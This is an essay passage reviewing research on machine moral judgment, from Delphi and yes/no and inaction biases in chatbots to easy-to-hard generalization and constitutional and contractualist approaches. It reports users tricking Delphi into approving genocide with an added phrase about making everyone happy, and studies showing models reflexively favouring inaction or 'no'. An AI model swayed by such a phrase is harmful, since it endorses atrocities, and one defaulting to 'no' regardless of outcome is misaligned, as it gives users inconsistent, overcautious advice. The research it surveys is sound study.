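In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a more ambitious system trained on about 1.7 million judgments, including some from ETHICS. Members of the public could type in any act, and Delphi classed it as good, bad or discretionary and added a short verdict in words. It had no separate label for acts that divide people deeply. "Discretionary" suits a question like whether to wear a hat, but few people on either side of the abortion debate regard abortion as a matter of taste.

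Delphi agreed with human judges about 92% of the time on its makers' tests. But members of the public soon got it to approve of dreadful acts, including genocide, by adding a phrase about making everybody happy. Few of the people who supplied the training data would have been fooled by this. Delphi had learned which words usually go with approval, and the tests included too few awkward combinations of words to reveal the problem.

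### Biases in today's models

Current chatbots give far better moral advice than Delphi did, but their answers can still depend on how a question is worded. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025; described in the press by Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*) compared four language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday stories from the same kind of Reddit forum that had supplied material for ETHICS.

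To look for the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version its developer fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot fine-tuning causes the biases. It does not show that human ratings are the cause, because chatbot fine-tuning also includes example answers and developers' rules about caution. The comparison also covered only one family of models.

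Raters could still miss such a bias. One rater may find "No, I wouldn't report your colleague" prudent, and another may find "No, I wouldn't keep quiet about your colleague" principled. Only someone who sees both answers can tell that the model's advice is inconsistent.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this on a larger scale in *OMIT the Action*. In one of their 218 scenarios, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version he waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell him to go ahead. In the other he is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. The table shows how often eight models, most of them small or no longer current, answered "no" both times.

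| Model | "No" to both versions | "Yes" to both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

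The larger model in each family did better. The first column is not enough by itself, because Gemini (last row) rarely favoured inaction but often favoured action whatever the outcome.

Lee and colleagues deliberately chose hard scenarios. They had a language model answer each candidate scenario from five philosophical points of view, and kept it only if at least two of those views consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On the selected scenarios, the eight models answered "no" to both versions about 30% of the time on average, compared with about 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. The bias was much weaker where moral theories agree, so a developer who tests only simple cases will underestimate it.

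Newer models still have problems of this kind, but the problems differ from model to model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), ten recent models from three companies gave about 1.35 million answers to questions about 20 dilemmas. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing a course of action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as A and B. These variations can distinguish a bias toward the word "no" from an objection to the course of action.

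On Huang's scale, 0 means no bias and −1 means always answering "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the answer printed second. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased at −0.08. But when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. An ordinary check with reversed questions would miss this bias.

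Huang also found that when models stated their decisions in their own words, the verdicts generally matched their ratings on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. So these models do seem to have fairly stable leanings on the dilemmas, and a forced yes-or-no question is a bad way to measure them. Oh and Demberg (2025) had already found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models match human moral judgments do not hold up.

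No sensible moral view makes the fate of a deer depend on which answer comes first on the page, but calling the preference for inaction a "bias" involves a moral judgment. Someone might refuse both to order the killing and to prevent it because she thinks the decision is her friend's, and many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers who remove biases first have to decide which ones a model should keep, and that this is an ethical decision. A developer who trains a model to give the same outcome in both versions of every scenario has taken a side on whether the difference between acting and not acting matters morally.

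### From simple cases to hard ones

People's moral judgments are most consistent and most widely shared in simple cases, so a developer might train a system only on those and hope that it also judges hard cases well. Researchers have tested this kind of "easy-to-hard generalization" mostly on questions with known answers, and their findings conflict.

The most systematic recent test is *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). Kordi and colleagues used the past answers of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks, including school science, mathematics and multi-step reasoning. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the model and the question as the two items compared.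 They sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned language models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

Training on one difficulty level helped mostly with neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between levels widened, and sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than it had before fine-tuning. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were at best weakly related to how hard the problems were for the models. A moral case that every rater finds simple may therefore not be simple for a model trained on it.

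*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports training language models on problems about small networks of points and lines, then testing them on larger networks. Every training method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on these harder problems, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues used only fine-tuning, so the two results are compatible. They also describe a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, in which reward models trained on easy tasks could generalize to harder ones even when fine-tuned language models might not. This is relevant because chatbot training relies on reward models.

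None of these experiments tested moral questions, where there is reason to expect more trouble. A child who learns to add two-digit numbers has learned the rule she needs for ten-digit numbers. But simple moral cases may leave out how much one consideration counts against another, which hard cases depend on.

Suppose that in the kidney model, one woman gives each extra year of life a weight of 0.3 and each child a weight of 0.5, while another gives them 0.1 and 2. In a simple case, patient A would gain 20 more years than patient B and has two more children. A scores 7 points higher than B for the first woman and 6 points higher for the second, so both choose A more than 99% of the time. In a hard case, A would gain ten more years but B has two more children. A now scores 2 points higher for the first woman and 3 points lower for the second, so the first chooses A 88% of the time and the second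 5%. A thousand simple cases would hardly distinguish the two women, so a system trained on those cases would have to base its answer to the hard case on something other than that training data.

Simple moral judgments may be enough, because language models have already been trained on a great deal of writing about hard cases, and the simple judgments need only steer them towards the better parts of it. To test this, researchers would need hard moral cases with answers that people have reason to trust, and Kordi and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to areas where reliable answers are hard to obtain. Researchers could use questions that once divided people and no longer do, such as whether a husband may legally control his wife's property, but any current model has also been trained on text that shows how those disputes were settled.

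### Better ways of asking

The most direct way to find out whether a judgment is stable is to ask the same question again. In the kidney experiment, repeated pairs took up 12 of the 60 questions in each session, and most people dropped out before completing three sessions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that companies repeat only a small share of items, which would be much cheaper. Repetition helps catch slips and cases where people have no opinion, but not mistakes they make consistently.

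If raters also explain their answers, a developer has a better chance of telling a slip from a change of mind. If a rater writes "I hadn't noticed that B has two children", the developer has a reason to prefer her second answer. If she writes "not sure, they seem about equal", the developer has a reason not to train on either choice as a firm verdict. Explaining takes longer than clicking, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. But explanations also matter because a system can match Maria's verdicts for reasons she would find appalling. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) points out that most research checks only whether a system and a person reach the same verdict, although people expect an AI system to justify its moral decisions as much as a human would.

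Raters can also report how sure they are. If they all choose answer A over answer B, a wider gap between the two scores always fits their choices better, so the gap grows until another part of the training limits it. If the raters say they are 60% sure that A is better, the developer can aim for a gap of 0.41 instead.

A single score hides the difference between uncertainty within a person and disagreement between people. The gap is also 0.41 when 60% of raters firmly choose A and 40% firmly choose B. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment want systems to keep such disagreement visible, for example by predicting the range of people's answers or by adapting to different users. Showing the disagreement is more honest than reporting the majority view as the answer. But a hospital with one kidney still has to choose who gets it, and the range of opinion does not settle that choice.

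Apparent disagreement can also be noise. If all raters hold the same view but each answers wrongly by mistake 20% of the time, the data will look as though 20% of them disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues add that raters may understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. A company that treats this as a clash of values might build two versions of a product when it should have clarified the instructions to raters.

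### Written principles and agreements

Another approach is to collect fewer human verdicts and write down principles instead. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a list of principles to criticize and revise its own answers. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and those comparisons replace many of the human ratings of harmfulness. This costs much less than paying people for each verdict. Anyone can also read the principles and object to them, which isn't practical with a million individual ratings.

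Principles don't settle the hard cases, however, because they can conflict. "Respect a competent patient's refusal" and "prevent lasting injury" are both good principles, but they conflict in Maria's case. The developers must then rank them or leave the model to balance them using what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no made their answers more consistent and reduced the bias towards inaction, though in some cases the bias towards action increased.

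Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that the people affected would agree to, or could not reasonably reject, under suitable conditions. Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI systems should aim at such agreements. Real negotiation among everyone affected would be far too slow, so they want systems to approximate its result with shortcuts that take less effort but are less accurate. A system might follow an established rule in an ordinary case, because people have in effect already agreed to it, and work through what each party would accept when a case is unusual and the stakes are high.

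For the physiotherapist, this could mean asking which rule patients and therapists would accept before knowing how any session would go. They might agree that the therapist must stop when a patient tells him to, unless she has told him beforehand to keep going. Choosing a rule this way could be better than a vote among onlookers because it takes into account how the rule would burden each person.

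The proposal also addresses one of the worst problems with majority votes, which is that they can exclude the people they harm. The Liverpool merchants agreed among themselves about the slave trade, but a fair agreement would have had to include the people they sold. A contractualist system would have to account for what those people could accept.

The system could still misjudge what the parties would accept. In 1750, it would have learned what enslaved people would accept largely from what others wrote about them, and nearly all of those writers were free. Someone also has to decide who counts as a party, since animals and people who will be born in two hundred years can't negotiate. The question Levine and colleagues propose is better than asking which answer raters prefer, but developers still have to supply part of the answer themselves.

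### Are preferences the wrong target?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people's preferences are the wrong target, however well developers measure them. Using a single score assumes that a person can trade off everything they care about on one scale, but someone torn between loyalty to a friend and honesty to a stranger may have no such scale. A record of preferences also omits the reasons for them. Two people may both prefer that a hospital tell patients the truth, one because she thinks patients have a right to know and the other because he fears lawsuits. If the risk of lawsuits disappears, their preferences will differ, and nobody could have predicted this from their earlier choices alone.

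They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. We judge nurses in roughly this way. A good nurse follows standards that her profession, her patients and the law have worked out over time, rather than doing whatever most patients would prefer or acting on her own theory of ethics. People can appeal to those standards to criticize her.

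This is a strong objection to treating raters' choices as moral judgments. A rater who compares two answers about Maria's case may choose one because it is shorter or kinder in tone, but that choice will train the reward model as if it were a judgment about what the physiotherapist did. If developers instead asked raters whether each answer met a stated standard, such as describing Maria's refusal accurately, they would get narrower judgments that other people could check.

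But people would still have to use moral judgment to set the standards. They would make fewer decisions than raters do, and they could spend months on each one and include the people affected, whereas a rater may have ten seconds to judge two paragraphs. It is less certain that their answers would be more stable, because Rehren found that general moral judgments are no more stable than judgments about dilemmas.
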